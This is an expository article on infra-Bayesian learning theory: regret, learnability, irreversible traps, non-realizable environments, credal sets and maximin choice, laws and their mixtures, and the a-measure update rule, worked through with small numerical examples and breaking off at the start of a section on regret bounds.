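# Infra-Bayesian learning in environments with irreversible traps and no exact model

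## Why do traps and missing models defeat ordinary learning agents?

Infra-Bayesian learning is a mathematical theory of agents that learn to act in a world they cannot model exactly. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it as an alternative to the standard Bayesian account, in which an agent assigns probabilities to complete descriptions of the world and updates those probabilities as it makes observations. An infra-Bayesian agent uses weaker hypotheses, called laws, which describe some regularities of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

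The theory belongs to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. Most performance guarantees in that field assume that the agent can recover from any mistake and that its list of candidate models includes the true world. Both assumptions are doubtful outside a simulator, because machines can break permanently and no list includes a complete model of the world. Kosoy and Appel designed their theory to handle the incomplete list. Permanent damage is a separate problem, as the standard definitions show.

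### What it means to learn an environment

In each round an agent takes an action and receives an observation. An *environment* is a rule giving the probability of each observation after every history of actions and observations. A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action after every such history. Each round also brings a reward between 0 and 1.

Later rewards count for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the total is (1 − γ)(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …), where r₀ is the reward in the first round, r₁ the reward in the second, and so on. The factor 1 − γ keeps the total between 0 and 1, so a steady reward of 0.6 gives a total of 0.6 for any γ. The agent's planning horizon is very roughly 1/(1 − γ) rounds, which is a hundred at γ = 0.99 and a million at γ = 0.999999. Letting γ approach 1 therefore models an ever longer life.

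Write V(π, e, γ) for the expected total that policy π earns in environment e. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines the *regret* of π as its shortfall against the best policy for that environment:

Reg(π, e, γ) = max over π′ of V(π′, e, γ) − V(π, e, γ)

This comparison is demanding because the best policy π′ may depend on full knowledge of e, which the agent lacks. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) instead uses undiscounted sums over m rounds and requires regret to grow more slowly than m. In both cases, the average loss per round must approach zero in the long run.

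A class H of environments is *learnable* if there is a single family of policies, one policy π_γ for each discount factor, such that

Reg(π_γ, e, γ) → 0 as γ → 1, for every e in H.

The policy may change with γ. It may not change with e, since the agent does not know which environment it is in.

The easiest learnable classes consist of *bandits*, environments in which each round's observation depends only on that round's action. The name comes from slot machines. Suppose a gambler has three machines with fixed but unknown payout rates. If γ = 0.99999, spending a thousand rounds trying them all loses at most 1 percent of the total discounted payout. After that, the gambler can mostly play the machine with the best record and occasionally check the others. The share lost to exploring shrinks toward zero as γ approaches 1.

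A Bayesian agent adds a *prior*, a starting probability for each environment in the class. A *Bayes-optimal* policy maximizes expected reward averaged over the prior. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every member positive probability, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn the class. For such a class, the exact prior hardly matters in the long run. But some very small classes are not learnable, so the result does not apply to them.

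### Three doors

A *trap* is an action, or a short run of actions, whose damage to future reward the agent can never undo. Suppose an agent chooses one of three doors in the first round and can never switch. One of doors A and B pays 1 in every round and the other pays 0, but the agent doesn't know which. The agent does know that door C pays 0.6 in every round.

The class has just two environments, one for each position of the good door, and the truth is certainly one of them. Let a policy choose the doors with probabilities p_A, p_B and p_C. The best possible reward is 1 in both environments, so the regrets are:

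- if A is the good door, 1 − p_A − 0.6·p_C
- if B is the good door, 1 − p_B − 0.6·p_C

Because p_A + p_B = 1 − p_C, the two regrets sum to 1 − 0.2·p_C, which is never below 0.8. The regret is therefore at least 0.4 in at least one of the two environments. Always choosing C gives 0.4 in both, tossing a coin between A and B gives 0.5 in both, and always choosing A gives 0 in one and 1 in the other. Since γ doesn't appear in the calculation, a longer life doesn't change these regrets. If the agent opens A or B, it learns which door was good, but one round too late to use that knowledge.

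A Bayes-optimal policy still exists here, but it depends entirely on the prior. The agent opens A if it gives A a probability above 0.6, opens B if that probability is below 0.4, and chooses C in between. An agent that is 90 percent sure of A and wrong ends with regret 1, with no chance to correct its prior first. If the prior gives A and B equal probability, the lowest possible average regret over the two environments is 0.4. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls such a minimum "irreducible regret", which arises when a policy cannot observe which of two situations it is in and no single policy is optimal in both.

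Leike gives the older two-door version, from Marcus Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, in which one action leads to "heaven" and the other to "hell", and a twin environment swaps them. Without the 0.6 door, the regrets in the two environments sum to exactly 1. In Kosoy's variant, which is closer to ordinary life, the agent receives a reward of 1 each time it repeats a harmless action, but using the other action once puts it in a state where the reward is 0 forever. If a twin environment swaps the two actions, every algorithm's regret grows in proportion to time in at least one of the two environments. All these calculations treat the two environments as separate hypotheses, and merging them into one infra-Bayesian law changes the result.

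The same arithmetic appears in work on planning with learned world models. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) constructs two environments with the same average prediction. In both, a crossing leads to the goal in T steps and a detour takes longer, but in one the crossing ends in an irreversible failure with probability p. A planner given only the average prediction must act the same way in both, and its total lost time across the two is at least p(L − T)/2, rounded down, where L is the length of the episode. This trap is milder than the doors because, under some further assumptions, the planner proposed in the paper loses no time in either environment, whereas no computation before choosing lets an agent tell door A from door B.

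Theorists have mostly avoided the problem, and Kosoy describes two usual ways of doing so. One is to assume that the environment has no traps. The other is to divide time into episodes, and either reset the world after each or score each episode from wherever the previous ones left the agent, so that a policy can fall into a trap and still score well. Leike uses a version of the no-traps assumption called recoverability, which requires that an agent switching late to the optimal policy still get nearly all the value that an optimal start would have secured.

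A weaker goal is *asymptotic optimality*, which requires only that an agent eventually do as well as is possible from its current situation, so even an agent stuck in a trap can meet it. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that if an agent is guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, and the true environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 the agent is either destroyed or incapacitated, meaning that it permanently loses the ability to bring about its destruction. Such an agent must keep retrying every computable course of action, because in some environment it cannot rule out, one more try would lead to maximal reward forever.

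### Worlds missing from the list

Even if no mistake is permanent, the learning guarantees cover only the environments in H. *Realizability* is the assumption that the true environment is exactly one of these, and it is very unlikely to hold for an agent that is part of the world it describes.

A complete model of the world would have to include the machine running the model, along with everything else, and the machine doesn't have enough memory for that. There is also a logical obstacle, which more memory would not remove. If an agent could compute an exact prediction of its own next action, it could follow a policy of doing the opposite, which would make the prediction false. Other agents cause the same problem, since each may be trying to model the rest, including their models of it. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy described the classical picture of a reinforcement learner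 as an input channel and an output channel with no physical world, and called the effort to repair that picture "closely related to non-realizability".

Leike's thesis partly overcomes the logical obstacle by constructing a class of environments large enough for Bayesian agents to include one another among their hypotheses. However, the class is only limit computable, meaning that a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the right answer, but nobody can tell from the output when they have settled. A physical computer therefore can't get an exact model this way.

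David Matolcsi, who has written explanations of infra-Bayesianism and a mostly critical review of it, devised an example to show that a nearly right list may not be good enough. The version below uses rewards.

1. The agent has two actions. X pays 1 and Y pays 0, always. Each round it also sees a symbol, 0 or 1, which has no bearing on the reward. The right policy is to play X forever.
2. Every hypothesis in the class is a bandit.
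3. The policy under study plays Y for as long as the symbols so far read 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. At the first break in the pattern it switches to X and never goes back.
4. Take any bandit in which Y produces the symbol 1 with probability p. The chance that the first 2n symbols fit the pattern is (p(1 − p))ⁿ, which is at most one in 4ⁿ. The pattern soon breaks, and the policy wastes fewer than 2.2 rounds on average. Its regret is therefore below 2.2·(1 − γ), which goes to zero as γ approaches 1. By the definition above, this policy learns the class of bandits.
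5. Put the policy in a world that simply alternates 0, 1, 0, 1 forever. The pattern never breaks, the policy plays Y in every round, and its regret is 1, the worst possible score.

The agent would still fail if the world were slightly noisy, because the policy can have a looser trigger, such as "the zeros and ones are nearly balanced and almost never repeat", which is still very unlikely over a long run under every bandit.

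Widening the class of hypotheses does not remove the problem. An agent whose hypotheses include all finite-state machines must do well on the alternating sequence, which a two-state machine produces, but it can still fail on other simple patterns. *A very non technical introduction to infra bayesianism*, Matolcsi's shorter account, gives the example of a sequence that is 1 at every position whose number is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1) and 0 everywhere else. No finite-state machine can produce this sequence for long, so a policy can guess every symbol of it wrong and still have almost no regret on the whole class. Every fourth symbol is 0, which is easy to spot, but none of the agent's hypotheses can specify that regularity while leaving the other symbols open. Laws can, and *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) describes the realizability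 assumption as "much weaker and more realistic" once a hypothesis is a set of distributions.

As Matolcsi admits, nobody would build the policy in step 3 on purpose. A Bayes-optimal agent would not adopt it either, since Y yields less reward than X whatever happens. The example shows what a regret guarantee permits and does not predict how a trained system will behave. But sensible methods also go wrong when the environment is outside the class of hypotheses they consider. For example, a forecaster might assume that a sequence comes from a coin of fixed unknown bias and estimate the bias from the running tally. Suppose the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. At the end of each long run, the forecaster gives a probability of about two thirds to the side that has just come up, but the next run consists entirely of the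 other side.

Bayes-optimality gives no general protection once observations affect reward. In another of Matolcsi's examples, playing Y slightly reduces reward and observing the symbol 1 reduces it ten times as much. The agent doesn't know that its actions have no influence on the symbols. The symbols happen to spell out a Morse code message saying that playing Y until round 1,000 will bring a long run of zeros. The zeros never come, and a new message gives round 10,000 instead. For certain priors, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps playing Y until roughly round 0.18/(1 − γ), a share of its lifetime that does not shrink as γ approaches 1. Every effect that the hypotheses predict wears off after finitely many rounds, so the hypothesis class contains no traps and is learnable. The agent fails only because the true environment is not in that class.

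### Two separate problems

Traps and missing models can occur separately or together. Kosoy's example of both is controlling a spacecraft, which is expensive and breakable, when no simulation fully captures the physical world.

| | No traps | Traps |
|---|---|---|
| Exact model on the list | Slot machines with fixed unknown payout rates: average regret goes to zero | The three doors: regret of at least 0.4 in one of the two environments |
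| No exact model on the list | The alternating sequence, for an agent that considers only bandits: regret can reach 1 despite the guarantee | A spacecraft whose simulator omits some of the physics: the guarantee does not cover the true world, and one wrong command can lose the craft |

Traps and missing models are separate problems, and solving one does not solve the other. The agent at the doors has exact models of both possible environments and still cannot get its regret below 0.4 in both. The agent watching the alternating sequence lacks an exact model even though it faces no trap, since it could abandon Y at any moment and lose nothing further.

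The usual remedies work against each other. A longer list is more likely to include the true environment, but also more likely to include a pair of environments like the two with the doors. The class of all computable environments contains such pairs, which is why Leike concludes that the general reinforcement learning problem is not learnable. Conversely, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) reports that a popular way to deal with irreversible harm is Bayesian inference over models of the world, which lets the agent judge a dangerous action without trying it. That method needs a prior that contains the true model or a good approximation to it, and the spacecraft's controller may have neither.

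## How does an infra-Bayesian agent represent ignorance, choose and update?

The spacecraft's controller may know a lot about the craft without having an exact model of it. Tests might show that a worn valve opens on between 60 and 80 percent of commands, but give no reason to favor any figure in that range. A Bayesian agent must pick a figure or spread probabilities over the range, and either way it ends up with a single probability that the valve will open on the next command. An infra-Bayesian agent keeps the whole range and judges each plan by its result at the figure that is worst for that plan.

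### Ranges instead of single probabilities

Decision theorists usually illustrate the idea with a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Urn I contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Urn II contains 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball from each urn. A ticket names an urn and a color, and pays 1 if that color is drawn from that urn and 0 otherwise. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) reports that people usually put the same price on red and black within each urn but pay less for the tickets on urn II.

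A Bayesian could not set these prices, whatever their prior. If q is the probability of drawing red from urn II, the red ticket is worth q and the black ticket is worth 1 − q, so the pair is worth exactly 1. The pair for urn I is also worth 1, so the urn II tickets cannot both be cheaper than both urn I tickets.

The prices make sense for someone who has a different kind of uncertainty about each urn. *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty over possibilities to which the agent assigns no probabilities. The agent represents it with a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions. With only two colors, a distribution is a single number, the probability of red, and a credal set is an interval from q_min to q_max. The agent values each ticket at its worst point in the interval, so the red ticket is worth q_min and the black ticket is worth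 1 − q_max. If the interval for urn II runs from 0.4 to 0.6, both of its tickets are worth 0.4, while the tickets for urn I are worth 0.5.

The interval can also represent partial information. An agent that learns that at most 25 of the balls are red can use the interval from 0 to 0.25, which makes the red ticket worthless and the black ticket worth 0.75. An agent with no information uses the interval from 0 to 1, which makes each ticket worthless by itself.

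This differs from having a probability and not trusting it much. A Bayesian who considers 40 and 60 red balls equally likely computes a probability of 0.5 for red and pays 0.5 for the ticket, the same as for urn I, because doubt about the contents doesn't affect the price of a single draw.

Prices based on intervals do not add up in the usual way. With the interval from 0.4 to 0.6, each urn II ticket is worth 0.4 but the pair is worth 1, because one of the two must pay. Kosoy said on AXRP that the more elegant way to see the whole theory is in terms of how it values reward schemes. An ordinary probability distribution assigns each reward scheme an expected value, and the value of a sum is always the sum of the values. A credal set assigns each scheme its lowest expected value, and a combination can be worth more than the sum of its parts because the parts hedge one another.

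### Why convexity costs nothing

A set of distributions is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. Requiring convexity may look like an extra assumption. For example, if a reliable witness reports that urn II contains either exactly 40 or exactly 60 red balls, the probability of drawing red is either 0.4 or 0.6, not a value in between.

Filling in the gap changes no decision. A ticket's expected reward at an intermediate point, say 0.5, is a weighted average of its expected rewards at 0.4 and 0.6, so it cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. The worst case is therefore the same for the two points as for the whole interval. This holds for any number of outcomes and any reward scheme, since expected reward is always linear in the probabilities. Requiring the set to be closed, meaning that it includes its own boundary, also changes no decision. Closure ensures that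 a worst member exists, where otherwise there might be only a sequence of ever worse ones. Kosoy concludes that a set and its closed convex hull are "equivalent for all practical purposes".

The averages must be taken over everything the agent will see. Suppose someone draws from urn II a hundred times, replacing the ball each time. The averages of "40 red throughout" and "60 red throughout" describe a person who picks one of the two urns at random before the first draw and then keeps it. Convexity requires only these averages, so it does not add a person who switches urns from draw to draw. An agent can learn which of two fixed urns it faces, but it cannot use past draws to predict an unpredictable switcher's next choice.

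### Choosing by the worst case

Let κ be a credal set over the possible states of the world, and let r(a, b) be the reward for action a in state b. The *maximin rule* selects

a* = argmax over a of [ min over ν in κ of E_ν[r(a, b)] ].

For each action, the agent finds the lowest expected reward under any distribution ν in κ, then takes the action for which this value is highest. The minimum is taken over expected rewards, not outcomes. For example, urn I has only one distribution, which gives its red ticket an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent choosing between that ticket and a sure payment of 0.45 takes the ticket, even though the ticket's worst outcome is 0.

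The rule is decades older than infra-Bayesianism. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Azam and colleagues, 2026) traces the ideas behind it to Isaac Levi, whose 1980 book represented a person's beliefs as a set of probability functions, and to Peter Walley, whose 1991 book built a theory of the lowest expected values that such sets allow. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave the rule itself a foundation in 1989 by showing that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain axioms, including one that expresses a preference for hedging, chooses as if judging each option by its worst case over a set of priors.

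Mathematically, the agent is playing a game against an opponent who minimizes its reward. Infra-Bayesians call this opponent *Murphy*, after the law that whatever can go wrong will. The name stands for the "min" in the formula, and using the theory doesn't require believing that nature is hostile. Kosoy describes Murphy as a way of representing aversion to the part of the risk that has no probabilities.

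Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent can gain by choosing at random, as players can in other games. Suppose the agent knows nothing about urn II and may have one of its tickets for free. Either ticket, red or black, guarantees an expected reward of only 0. But if the agent tosses a fair coin to decide, its expected reward is 0.5·q + 0.5·(1 − q), which is 0.5 whatever the urn contains.

The trick depends on a coin that Murphy cannot influence, and a real agent may not have one. Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, note that a random number generator may be biased, insecure or missing, and that a nanobot may be too small to contain a good one. They therefore have the agent follow a deterministic policy and treat any generator as part of the environment. Consulting the generator is an action, the number it returns is an observation, and the agent's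 hypotheses can allow for a bad generator as they would for any other faulty equipment.

Pessimism guarantees the agent a minimum expected reward. If the true distribution is in κ, the expected reward is at least the value the agent computed, and it is higher if the true distribution is more favorable than the one Murphy would choose. Planning for the best case gives no such guarantee. However, the guaranteed minimum can be very low if κ is wide, and the rule does not prevent an agent from using a set so wide that every action looks equally bad.

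### From credal sets to laws

Kosoy told AXRP that when she began the work, she had probably heard only the general idea of imprecise probability, as this field is usually called. Its methods were established in mathematical economics. She and Appel, whose forum name is Diffractor, brought them to reinforcement learning in a series of online posts published in August 2020. They credit Kosoy with almost all the ideas and theorems, and Appel with the writing and the detailed proofs. In a later note they call the posts' notation obsolete and recommend a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb. This change in notation is one reason the same objects have different names in the literature.

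The posts grew out of an earlier result about pure prediction, in which a forecaster has a list of properties that a sequence might have, such as "every other bit is 0". Each property is represented by the convex set of all distributions that have it. The forecasts eventually conform to every property on the list that holds, even if no computable model describes the whole sequence. Unlike a forecaster, an agent affects what it sees through its actions, so a single credal set isn't enough to describe its prospects.

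The missing piece is the policy. The construction has three steps.

1. Take a set of environments.
2. Fix a policy π. Together with π, each environment produces one probability distribution over complete histories of actions and observations.
3. Collect these distributions and fill in the averages and the boundary. The result is a credal set, Λ(π).

A *law* is the rule Λ that assigns such a credal set to every policy. Murphy knows the agent's policy and picks the worst distribution in Λ(π). The *worst-case value* of the policy is the expected reward it gets when Murphy chooses,

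V(π, Λ) = min over ν in Λ(π) of E_ν[total reward],

and the *value* of the law is the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves. Because Murphy chooses after the policy is fixed, the framework also covers environments that contain a predictor of the agent's policy, as in Newcomb's problem, where the contents of one box depend on a forecast of whether the agent will take that box alone or a second box as well.

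In Kosoy's traffic-light example, the residents of a neighborhood drive either to the beach or to the cinema. The expected total number of trips is constant, but the split between the two roads depends on the weather, the films and the light settings in ways nobody can model. A law can fix the expected total and leave the split to Murphy. If a setting keeps the beach road moving but makes cinema traffic wait, the agent then evaluates it as if everyone drove to the cinema, because Murphy can send them there. The agent doesn't need to know how drivers choose, or even to assume that small changes in the lights produce small changes in behavior.

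A law can also describe the sequence from the previous section, in which every fourth symbol is 0 and a finite-state machine cannot produce the rest. The law contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to a 0 at each fourth position, and it does not restrict the other symbols. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each symbol it guesses correctly. Murphy can make every unrestricted symbol the opposite of what a deterministic policy guesses, so the value of this law over a long horizon is about 0.25 per symbol. The agent can guarantee this by guessing 0 at every fourth position. A policy that guesses every symbol wrong gets 0, and infra-Bayesian regret measures this kind of shortfall.

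If a Bayesian agent puts a probability distribution over everything the law allows and takes the average, it gets a single distribution, with a definite forecast for every symbol, including those it knows nothing about. Kosoy argued on AXRP that an agent can work only with distributions simple enough for it to compute, so a Bayesian agent is in effect certain that the world is that simple. A law, by contrast, can allow some features of the world to be simple and others to be uncomputable.

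One might also ask why the theory doesn't stop at sets of environments, which are easier to picture than laws. The reason is that different sets can be impossible to tell apart. Imagine two actions and two outcomes, both numbered 0 and 1. In one environment the outcome is always 0, and in another it is always 1. Now add a third, in which the outcome equals the action. An agent that takes action 0 gets the same result from this third environment as from the one that always yields 0, and an agent that takes action 1 gets the same result as from the one that always yields 1. For every deterministic policy the credal set is exactly what it was before the addition. The set of environments has grown but the law has not changed, and Diffractor and Vanessa accordingly treat the law as the more fundamental object. (Their term for it was "belief function".)

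### Two ways to combine laws

An agent will usually consider many laws at once, and it can be unsure about them in two ways. If it can assign them weights, it forms a *mixture*: it computes the worst case under each law separately and averages the results. If it has no basis for weights, it has Knightian uncertainty between the laws as well, and Murphy chooses the law along with the distribution. For laws Λ₁, Λ₂, … with weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1, a policy π is worth

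- w₁·V(π, Λ₁) + w₂·V(π, Λ₂) + … under a mixture
- the smallest of V(π, Λ₁), V(π, Λ₂), … under Knightian uncertainty.

The worn valve shows how much these can differ. Suppose a valve from a sound batch opens with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and one from a defective batch with probability between 0.1 and 0.3. Using the valve gives a reward of 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't, while a backup procedure always gives 0.35. Records suggest 70 percent of the valves in service are from the sound batch.

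| How the agent combines the two laws | Resulting range for "the valve opens" | Worst-case value of using the valve | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with weights 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.45 to 0.65 | 0.45 | Valve |
| Knightian uncertainty between them | 0.1 to 0.8 | 0.1 | Backup |

Each row ends in a single credal set. In a mixture, Murphy picks one point from each interval and the agent takes their weighted average, so the lower end is 0.7·0.6 + 0.3·0.1 = 0.45. Under Knightian uncertainty, the agent takes the union of the two intervals and fills in the gap. A Bayesian who used the midpoint of each interval would value the valve at 0.7·0.7 + 0.3·0.2 = 0.55. If the backup had a value of 0.5, the Bayesian would still use the valve, while the agent with a mixture of laws would switch to the backup.

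The mixture answers the common complaint that an agent planning for the worst must be paralyzed by every conceivable disaster. In the discussion below the post by Diffractor and Vanessa, a reader imagined a gambler at a row of slot machines who knows that a meteor might come through the ceiling. If the meteor is part of one big credal set, Murphy always sends it, and the gambler should spend the day saying goodbye to loved ones. The reply was that the meteor belongs in a separate law with a small weight. Suppose gambling is worth 0.7 on an ordinary day and 0 if the meteor strikes, while saying goodbye is worth 0.3 and 0.05. With weights of 95 and 5 percent, gambling is worth 0.665 and saying goodbye about 0.29, so gambling is better. Under Knightian uncertainty, gambling is worth 0 and saying goodbye 0.05, so saying goodbye is better.

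If every policy has the same worst-case value under a law, that law doesn't affect the agent's choice, because it adds the same amount to each policy's total. "Anything might happen" is such a law, so the only drawback of including it in a mixture is that the other laws get less weight.

The weights are ordinary subjective probabilities, so the agent must still choose a prior over laws, though it needs the prior for a less ambitious purpose than a Bayesian does. At most one of a Bayesian's hypotheses can be true, whereas several laws can hold of the same world at once, such as "every fourth symbol is 0" and "every fifth symbol is 1 more often than not". A law's weight can therefore express how much the agent cares about doing well if that law holds, rather than the probability that it is the single true hypothesis. Complicated laws, which take longer to learn, can be given smaller weights.

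### A coin game that breaks the obvious update

A Bayesian updates by conditioning its distribution on what it observes. Doing the same to every distribution in the credal set and then applying the maximin rule again can go wrong, as Diffractor and Vanessa show with a small game.

Someone tosses a fair coin. The agent sees the result and says "heads" or "tails". It has Knightian uncertainty between two environments:

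- In COPY, the agent gets 1 if its word matches the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, the agent gets 0.5 if the coin landed tails, whatever it says. If the coin landed heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

There are four deterministic policies. Each figure below is an average over the two sides of the coin.

| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
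| Always say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Match the coin | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always say "heads" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say the opposite of the coin | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" however the coin lands. If it lands heads, the observation favors neither environment, because both gave heads a probability of one half. Conditional on heads, saying "heads" gets 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" gets 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for either word, so an agent that updates this way is indifferent and may well say "heads". It would then in effect follow the policy of matching the coin, which guarantees only 0.25, while the original plan guaranteed 0.5.

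The trouble arises because the best plan under worst-case choice often hedges. As Kosoy explained on AXRP, it balances one branch of events against another so that the agent doesn't do too badly overall in any environment. In the coin game, saying "tails" on tails earns a lot in COPY and less in REVERSE HEADS. The agent therefore needs to protect against REVERSE HEADS, which it does by saying "tails" on heads. If it discards the tails branch after seeing heads, it loses its reason for saying "tails".

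Conditioning in the obvious way does more damage when the agent can randomize. Suppose it says "tails" on tails, and says "heads" on heads with probability p. Its reward is 0.5 + 0.5p in COPY and 0.75 − 0.5p in REVERSE HEADS. The two are equal at p = 0.25, which guarantees 0.625. After conditioning on heads in this way, however, the rewards are p and 1 − p, and the agent prefers p = 0.5. With deterministic policies it was only indifferent, but here it departs from its plan, and the guarantee falls from 0.625 to 0.5.

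### Keeping account of what did not happen

The repair is to attach two numbers to each distribution. One is a scale λ, which records how probable the distribution made the events so far. The other is an offset b, which records the expected reward from branches that the observations have ruled out. Aryal and colleagues write the result as a pair (λμ, b), called an affine measure or *a-measure*, where μ is a probability distribution over histories. If f gives the reward of each history, the pair assigns it the value

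λ·E_μ[f] + b.

The agent's beliefs are now a set of such pairs, called an *infradistribution*, and the agent applies the maximin rule to these values. At first, every λ is 1 and every b is 0, so the set is equivalent to an ordinary credal set.

In the coin game both scales become 0.5 after heads. With "tails" already planned for tails, the branch that didn't happen was worth 0.5·1 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, and these are the offsets. The agent compares its options as follows:

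- Saying "heads" is worth 0.5·1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5·0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.25.
- Saying "tails" is worth 0.5·0 + 0.5 = 0.5 in COPY and 0.5·1 + 0.25 = 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS, so it guarantees 0.5.

These are the figures in the table for matching the coin and for always saying "tails". The agent keeps to its plan because it is still solving the problem it had at the start.

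Only the offset matters in the coin game, because both environments make heads equally likely. In general, the scale matters too. If distribution P gave the agent's observation a probability of 0.5 and distribution Q gave it 0.01, conditioning each one separately would treat them as equals afterwards and discard the fiftyfold difference in how well they predicted the observation.

Using the scale without the offset would be worse still. Suppose the agent must choose between action X, worth 0.2 under P and 0.9 under Q from here on, and action Y, worth 0.9 under P and 0.5 under Q. Scaling alone turns the values of X into 0.1 and 0.009, and those of Y into 0.45 and 0.005. For both actions the lower value comes from Q, because Q's values were multiplied by only 0.01, so the agent picks X based on the distribution that predicted badly. Now suppose that the branches it didn't reach were worth 0.5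 under both distributions. The offsets are 0.5·0.5 = 0.25 for P and 0.99·0.5 = 0.495 for Q. With these added, X guarantees 0.35 and Y guarantees 0.5, so the agent picks Y.

### The update rule

Let L be 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for all others. Let g give the reward of each history under the agent's plan, and write μ(·) for an expected value under μ. The update sends each pair to

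(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g)).

The left part of the new pair keeps only the probability of the histories that are still possible. The right part is the old offset plus the expected reward of the histories that the observation ruled out.

The agent then rescales the updated set, as in Bayes' rule. E(0) and E(1) are the lowest values that the updated set assigns to constant rewards of 0 and 1. The agent subtracts E(0) from every offset, then divides both parts of every pair by E(1) − E(0). In the coin game, E(0) = 0.25 and E(1) = 0.75. The scales return to 1, and the offsets become 0.5 for COPY and 0 for REVERSE HEADS. Saying "heads" now guarantees 0 and saying "tails" guarantees 0.5. Rescaling shifts and stretches all the values together, so it cannot change which option is best. It fails only if E(1) = E(0), which happens when Murphy can make everything after the observation irrelevant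 to the agent's reward. Bayes' rule also fails after an observation to which the agent gave probability zero.

With a single distribution, the new rule is Bayes' rule. The observation turns the pair (μ, 0) into (μL, c), where c is the expected reward from the excluded histories. Then E(0) = c and E(1) = μ(L) + c, so the rescaled pair is (μL/μ(L), 0), which is the ordinary conditional distribution with no offset. The agent can forget the branches it didn't reach because they add the same constant to every option. The constants can differ and affect the choice only when there are two or more distributions.

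The update also reduces to Bayes' rule for a mixture in which each law is a single distribution, since such a mixture is an ordinary Bayesian prior. With equal weights on P and Q above, the weight of P rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.01), or about 98 percent. If the laws contain more than one distribution, the agent updates each law by the new rule and multiplies its weight by that law's own E(1) − E(0), taken before the rescaling. This gap replaces the probability of the observation. It measures how much the agent can still gain or lose under the law, so a law that leaves nothing to gain or lose gets zero weight.

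Aryal and colleagues point out that the update without the rescaling is linear and creates no new corners, which lets a program represent a set with finitely many corners by those corners alone. Their program, the first implementation of such a learner, does this.

A Bayesian agent can update its beliefs without knowing its reward function. The new rule includes g, so an infra-Bayesian agent's beliefs after an observation depend on its reward function and on what it would have done after a different observation. In the coin game, suppose that the agent had foolishly committed itself to saying "heads" on tails. The offsets would be 0 for COPY and 0.25 for REVERSE HEADS. After seeing heads, saying "heads" would guarantee 0.25 and saying "tails" would guarantee 0, so the recommendation flips even though only the agent's plan for tails has changed.

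A skeptic may ask why an agent that has seen heads should care about tails at all, and no proof shows that it must. Kosoy noted on AXRP that the agent could also avoid the question by choosing a complete policy at the start and following it without ever updating. The offsets let an agent that reconsiders at every step make the same decisions. An agent that ignores them loses the guaranteed minimum it computed before its first move, and all the guarantees proved for infra-Bayesian learners are defined relative to that starting point.

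## What does infra-Bayesian regret promise when no hypothesis is exactly right?

An infra-Bayesian agent can compute a guaranteed minimum for each law on its list, but it does not initially know which laws hold. Infra-Bayesian regret measures how much the agent loses by not knowing this. Ordinary regret guarantees cover only environments on the agent's list, whereas an infra-Bayesian guarantee requires only that a law on the list be true, and that law may leave most of the environment undescribed.

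### The regret formula

Appel and Kosoy define this regret in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, where "robust" is their word for infra-Bayesian. An agent makes T decisions. In round t it takes an action a_t, sees an observation o_t and gets a reward r(a_t, o_t) between 0 and 1. A law M assigns to each action a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. The regret of an algorithm π against M is

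Reg(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of ( T·V(M) − E[r(a₁, o₁) + … + r(a_T, o_T)] ).

- V(M) is the value of the law, here the highest worst-case value of any single action. An agent that knew M from the start could guarantee T·V(M) over T rounds.
- θ is an environment. It is consistent with M if, after every history and for every action a, the distribution it uses belongs to M(a). It may use a different member of M(a) each time, depending on everything that has happened so far.
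- The expectation is the total reward that π collects in θ.
- The maximum over θ is Murphy's choice. It selects the consistent environment in which π falls furthest short.

In this version, Murphy responds to the action the agent actually takes, so tossing a coin no longer helps with the urn of unknown contents. If the coin picks the red ticket, Murphy can supply a black ball, so the free ticket is worth 0 instead of 0.5.

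The setting looks like a bandit, but it also covers longer tasks. An "action" can be a complete policy for one episode, and the "observation" can be everything that happens in that episode. (Each episode then starts afresh, which matters for irreversible damage.)

Infra-Bayesian regret compares the agent with V(M), which depends only on the law, whereas ordinary regret compares the agent with the best policy for the exact environment.

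### From a true law to a guaranteed reward

Suppose an algorithm's regret is at most R(T) against every law in a class H, and R(T)/T goes to zero as T grows, at a rate that depends on H. The main guarantee follows in four steps.

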